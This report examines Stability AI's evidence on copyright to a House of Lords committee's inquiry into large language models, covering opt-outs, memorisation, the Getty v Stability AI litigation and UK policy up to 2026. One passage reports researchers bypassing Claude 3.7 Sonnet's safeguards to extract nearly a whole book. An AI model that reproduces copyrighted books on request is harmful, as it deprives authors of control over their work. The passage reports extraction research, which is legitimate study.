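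Labour had also cancelled the exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh, which several members regretted. Vallance replied that exascale and AI computing were different, and that new machines in Bristol and Cambridge would increase the UK's public AI capacity thirtyfold. The government revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025, promising up to £750 million.

Support for sovereign models had meanwhile shifted towards specialised uses. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, proposed a set of medium-sized models trained on linked NHS records. The NHS would use them for free, while companies and academics would pay. Vallance called the opportunity "crucial" but did not commit to funding it.

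The committee examined the investment question further in a separate inquiry into how AI and creative technology companies could grow. Stowell said the resulting report drew heavily on the LLM inquiry (Hansard, *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2025).

In October 2025, the CMA used its new powers to give Google, Brooks's "one search engine", "strategic market status" in general search. This allowed the CMA to set rules for how Google treats users and competitors. The decision covered AI-generated answers in Google's search results but not, at that stage, its Gemini assistant.

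## What did Stability AI say about copyright, and how has it held up?

Stability AI wanted developers to be free to train on copyrighted work unless the copyright owner objected. The committee called unlicensed commercial use unfair, though it did not insist on licences in advance. The High Court has since accepted that the company's image model stores no copies of the photographs it was trained on. But researchers have extracted long passages of books from language models, which were the subject of the inquiry. The court did not decide whether a developer may train on copyrighted work in the UK without a licence, because Getty Images dropped that part of its case.

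### The law when Brooks testified

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of work to find patterns, including to train AI. In 2023, UK law allowed it without a licence for non-commercial research. A company that copied protected work in the UK to train a commercial model needed a licence or some other exception.

In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body responsible for copyright, proposed to allow commercial mining for any purpose. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee helped to stop this. According to its LLM report, the committee had criticised the plan in its earlier inquiry into the creative industries for undercutting businesses that relied on copyright. In April 2023 the government said it would not pursue a "broad copyright exception". The IPO then brought AI companies and rightsholders together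 to write a voluntary code by the summer, but they had agreed nothing when Brooks testified in September.

A March 2023 review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended that a government seeking an innovative AI industry should enable data mining and use existing copyright law to police what models produce. Brooks (2023) quoted this advice to the US Senate in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis*. Vallance later became a Labour science minister and answered the Lords debate on the committee's report.

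### The company's argument

Brooks set out most of Stability AI's argument at Q 4 of UK Parliament's transcript, when Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked where copyright fitted in. He first said that developers train language models on hundreds of billions or trillions of words, "a significant portion of the observable internet". He said models need this range to work at all, and developers need it to correct bias and toxicity.

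He then argued that a model learns the relationships between words and ideas from this material, "essentially how to read and write", and applies them to new tasks without keeping the material itself. At Q 11 he conceded that models can sometimes recall information that appears too often in their training data, but called this an "ancillary artefact".

Brooks believed that fair use protected such training "in jurisdictions such as the United States". UK law has no equally broad rule. To address creators' concerns, he offered an opt-out, under which developers may train on work unless its owner objects. He said the company had received about 165 million opt-out requests and would honour them in upcoming training.

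The government had said it would legislate if the two industries could not agree on a code for licensing data, and Brooks said at Q 8 that this set Britain apart from the EU, the US, Japan and Singapore. He warned that without clear and practical rules for training, investment "goes across the Channel or across the pond". At Q 11 he added that keeping the existing law would also push development abroad. He thought many of the TDM reforms that others had proposed would solve the problem.

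According to paragraph 250 of the committee's report, the written submission also favoured opt-outs over compulsory licences and gave the same warning about development moving abroad.

In its footnote to that paragraph, the committee wrote that Stability AI highlighted the EU's tiered approach to opt-outs "and licensing regimes in the US and Japan". The description of the EU is accurate. Research organisations there can mine work they have lawful access to, while rightsholders can opt out of mining by anyone else. But neither the US nor Japan has a general system of licences for AI training. Brooks told US senators in August 2023 that Japan, Singapore and the EU had created "safe harbors for AI training" with effects similar to fair use, and he grouped the countries in the same way in his oral evidence in London. The committee was paraphrasing the submission, so it may have compressed a comparison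 of copyright rules into a misleading phrase.

### Needing data and needing it free

Even if models need a great deal of data, that alone does not mean developers should have it without a licence. Hayleigh Bosher, a reader in intellectual property law at Brunel University London, told the committee on 7 November 2023 that there was no evidence that copyright was a barrier to innovation. According to UK Parliament's transcript, she said that many technology firms had not chosen the broadest exception when the IPO consulted on the subject, and that Musiio, a music AI company, had obtained licences.

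The IP Federation told the committee that a licensing framework was "not feasible for large scale AI", because no developer can negotiate with the owner of every web page. The committee noted, however, that some content aggregators reportedly offered access to trillions of words, and it recommended that the government help create large licensed datasets.

Later research has weakened the claim that useful language models are impossible without unlicensed work. In 2025 Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released *The Common Pile v0.1*, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, and these performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. The Llama models were respectable in 2023 but far from the best, so the experiment does not show that a developer could build a leading model this way.

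Stability AI's own music generator, Stable Audio, was a counterexample, because the company trained it on music licensed from the library AudioSparx. Ed Newton-Rex, who led the audio team, resigned in November 2023, about a week after Bosher gave evidence. He objected to the company's claim to the US Copyright Office that fair use covered training on copyrighted work. Fair use depends partly on the effect on the market for the original, and Newton-Rex argued that the output of generative models can compete with the work they were trained on. He later founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies developers who obtain consent for their training data.

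### Do models store what they learn?

Brooks became more careful over the year in describing whether models store the works they are trained on. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that "the model does not store the material", but admitted that a training defect called overfitting could let a determined user generate a "lookalike work". In his later statement to the Senate's AI forum, he wrote that "a properly trained model" does not store the works.

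*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested how likely language models were to continue short passages from books word for word. Most models had not memorised most of the books. But the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short excerpts at least half the time. The study also supports one of Brooks's arguments for openness, because its calculations required access to the models' weights.

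Closed models can reproduce books too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems. They bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got it to produce nearly all of the same Harry Potter book. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of it without a bypass, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

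These results fit Brooks's remark about overrepresented material, since popular books appear many times online. But they suggest that "ancillary artefact" is too mild a term. A model that can reproduce most of a famous book is a serious problem for its author, even if it can reproduce almost nothing from other books.

The storage argument also leaves out the copying that happens before and during training. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, told the committee that developers infringe copyright when they collect, store and handle books. He cited Books3, a database of about 120,000 pirated titles, which he said language models had ingested. When Senator Thom Tillis asked how many copies developers make in this process, Brooks did not give a number, replying that the trained model does not retain the images.

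UK law has an exception for some temporary copies, and Conway argued that it did not help developers because books have economic value. This slightly misstated the legal test, which is whether the temporary copy, rather than the original, has independent economic significance. Bosher also thought the exception was too narrow to cover LLMs.

She also rejected the comparison between a model and a reader. She said a person reads a novel to enjoy it, whereas a company copies a large dataset to build a business. Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had appeared with Brooks, thought models had left copyright's distinction between reading and copying "absolutely in tatters". He wanted institutions to set new rules for companies such as Stability AI.

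### What the 165 million opt-outs counted

The opt-out figure is a count of images, not artists. Spawning, a company that builds consent tools for creators, ran the website Have I Been Trained?, where people could search LAION-5B, a public list of about five billion image links and captions. Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on about two billion of those images. For Stable Diffusion 3, Stability AI agreed to honour the opt-outs that Spawning collected.

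According to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023), individuals used the website to opt out just over 40,000 of the first 80 million works. The other 79 million or so came through partnerships with platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock. Brooks gave no breakdown for the later total, which he had told US senators in July was over 160 million.

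The Decoder calculated that the first 80 million amounted to about 3% of the images used for Stable Diffusion. Even if all 165 million had been among those two billion images, more than 90% would have remained available for training. These figures are weak evidence of how many artists consented, because many would not have known the website existed.

Brooks mentioned no equivalent scheme for the authors of the text in his company's language models.

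Several witnesses objected to opt-outs in principle. Getty Images, which was already suing Stability AI, called them a way to "ask for forgiveness later" and said copyright law required permission in advance. Bosher agreed, saying that an opt-out makes sense only where an exception already allows the copying, and that otherwise the developer must ask first. *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough* argued that, in practice, developers were shifting the costs of their technology on to artists.

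Publishers' Licensing Services, which manages rights for publishers, called opt-outs "impractical" because models cannot easily unlearn what they have learned. Stability AI's promise applied only to future models, so an artist's objection did not change earlier versions. The company also could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

Richard Mollet of RELX, which publishes research and develops AI tools, had a more favourable view. He told the committee that the EU's opt-out regime "operates tolerably well", though it was still early days. He said a publisher can attach a machine-readable refusal to everything on its own platform, but it is harder to protect individual works scattered across the internet. DMG Media, publisher of the *Daily Mail*, said news sites could not always tell whether a company's web crawler was gathering pages for search or for AI training. Because these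 sites need search engines to find their pages, they risked losing readers if they blocked the crawler.

PetaPixel's *Stability AI Boss Admits to Using ‘Billions’ of Images Without Consent* (2023) reported that Brooks had also told Senator Mazie Hirono in Washington that there was "no arrangement in place" to pay for the images used in initial training. An opt-out lets creators refuse, but it doesn't pay those who are willing to take part.

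### Fair use and the threat to leave

Fair use is a defence under US law, so it cannot make unlicensed copying in London lawful. Brooks did not say that it could, but in his argument he did not explain to the committee why training would be lawful under the UK's existing rules. His request for reform suggests that he thought those rules inadequate.

The American position was not settled either. Bosher said that if training were obviously fair use, the parties would not be fighting about it in court. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers, but on different grounds. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had not produced enough evidence of harm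 to the market for their books, but he said that unlicensed training would be unlawful in many other circumstances.

Stability AI itself still faces claims there. In a lawsuit covered in Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*, the photography company Evox Productions accuses Stability AI and two others of using at least 100,000 car photographs without permission.

The warning about development moving abroad was more persuasive. Viscount Camrose, the minister, told the committee that anyone who intended to infringe copyright could easily train a model in another country. Stability AI had its headquarters in London, but Getty found no evidence that it had trained Stable Diffusion in the UK, which suggests that where a company is based matters little. This supports Brooks's point that strict rules may not keep training in Britain. British creators may therefore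 get neither payment nor a local AI industry unless the law can apply to models trained elsewhere.

### What the committee decided

In paragraphs 245 to 252 of its report, the committee sided with creators on the principle. It wrote that the value of LLMs "does not warrant the violation of copyright law or its underpinning principles". It also thought it unfair for technology firms to make large sums from rightsholders' data without permission or compensation.

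The committee called the application of copyright law to LLMs complex and did not rule on whether developers were breaking it. But it was disappointed that the government could not say how it interpreted the law. Camrose had preferred to wait for the courts to decide, which Rob Sherman of Meta thought might take a decade or more. The committee wrote that the government "cannot sit on its hands" for that long. It asked ministers to publish their view of whether copyright law gave enough protection and, if the law was uncertain, to set out options for changing it. It also said that if the IPO's talks had not produced a code by spring 2024, the government should prepare to settle the dispute itself, by legislation if necessary.

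The committee did not rule out Stability AI's preferred method. It said creators had to be "fully empowered to exercise their rights", but accepted that either system could achieve this. It wanted developers to disclose whether their crawlers were collecting data for AI training, which would address DMG Media's problem, and rightsholders to have a way to check the training data. These conditions would have required more of Stability AI than its existing system did, particularly for text.

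### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty's High Court case could have settled some of these questions, but much of it was dropped before judgment. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* and the other legal commentary report the following outcome.

| Getty's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stability AI infringed copyright by copying photographs during training | Getty dropped it, accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK |
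| Images generated by Stable Diffusion infringed copyright | Getty dropped it |
| Stability AI infringed Getty's rights in its databases | It fell with the claims above |
| Bringing Stable Diffusion into the UK and distributing it was secondary infringement | The court rejected it and allowed an appeal |
| Stability AI infringed Getty's trade marks | Getty won in part, and the court refused Stability AI permission to appeal |

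Secondary infringement covers importing or dealing in an infringing copy that somebody else may have made. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such a copy, because making them in the UK would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in the High Court on 4 November 2025 (*Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, 2025). She accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but held that the weights were not one because they had never contained or stored Getty's photographs.

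This clearly supported the second step of Brooks's argument, at least for that model. The trade mark finding was narrower. It concerned Getty watermarks on some images from early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data contained the watermarks many times.

A week later, the Munich Regional Court reached a different conclusion in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. It held that a language model's weights contained copies of song lyrics that the model had memorised. The two judgments applied different laws to different evidence, and it is harder to argue that a model stores no copies when it can reproduce lyrics. The EU's highest court may also take a strict view. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to that court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini assistant reproduces news articles.

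Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement in a further High Court judgment on 16 December (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy of the work. In the judge's view, the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). According to Mondaq, she also had wording added to the court's order to make clear that she had not ruled on the abandoned training claim.

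Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. A victory for Getty would matter most to developers of open models, because people in the UK download the weights, whereas a closed model can stay on a server abroad. But the appeal cannot revive the claim about training, the issue that most divided witnesses at the inquiry. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* discusses the limits of the case.

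### What ministers did about copyright

Four days after the committee published its report, the government announced that the IPO's working group would be unable to agree a code. The government's full response in May did not satisfy the committee. Baroness Stowell put copyright first among the areas where ministers needed to go further, according to Wiggin's *Generative AI and LLMs*. She complained that ministers would not say clearly whether copyright principles applied to LLMs or whether they would legislate. She also contrasted the money and attention given to AI safety with the failed talks on copyright.

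The Labour government came closer to Stability AI's position. In December 2024 it opened a consultation whose preferred choice, option 3, would let developers mine copyrighted work unless its owner objected. This was essentially the opt-out system that Brooks had wanted, but it would require more transparency from developers. In *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Open Future Foundation, Keller (2025) supported the proposal as similar to the EU's approach.

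Most respondents opposed the proposal. The government later reported that only 3% of those who answered its online survey chose option 3, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Creators had organised a large campaign, so these figures do not measure public opinion, but they made the proposal politically difficult.

Ministers meanwhile became clearer about the existing law. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark said that copying protected material in the UK infringes copyright unless the copier has a licence or an exception applies. Camrose had been unwilling to apply the law to LLMs so directly, though Clark still left the courts to decide how far the exceptions extend.

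In 2024 the Lords committee had been open to either opt-in or opt-out, but after a separate inquiry it clearly preferred that AI companies get permission first. Its March 2026 report (UK Parliament, 2026) called for "responsible, licensing-based" AI development, in which companies using British content obtain permission and pay for it. The committee also wanted sovereign models whose training data outsiders could examine. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* adds that the committee opposed weakening copyright law for "speculative AI gains" and said mixed messages from ministers had stalled licensing and investment.

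Later that month the government published its own report on copyright and AI, which said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. It wanted more evidence before changing the law. The rules on TDM were therefore the same as when Brooks asked for clarity in 2023.

In 2023 Tillis reminded Brooks that Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, had publicly suggested its models would one day be fully licensed. Brooks replied that the company was exploring ways to "fairly incentivize creators". The company has since moved some way towards licensing in music. It had already used licensed recordings when it announced partnerships with Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group in autumn 2025 to develop professional music tools using responsibly trained models. Neither agreement covered the images in Stable Diffusion's original training data.
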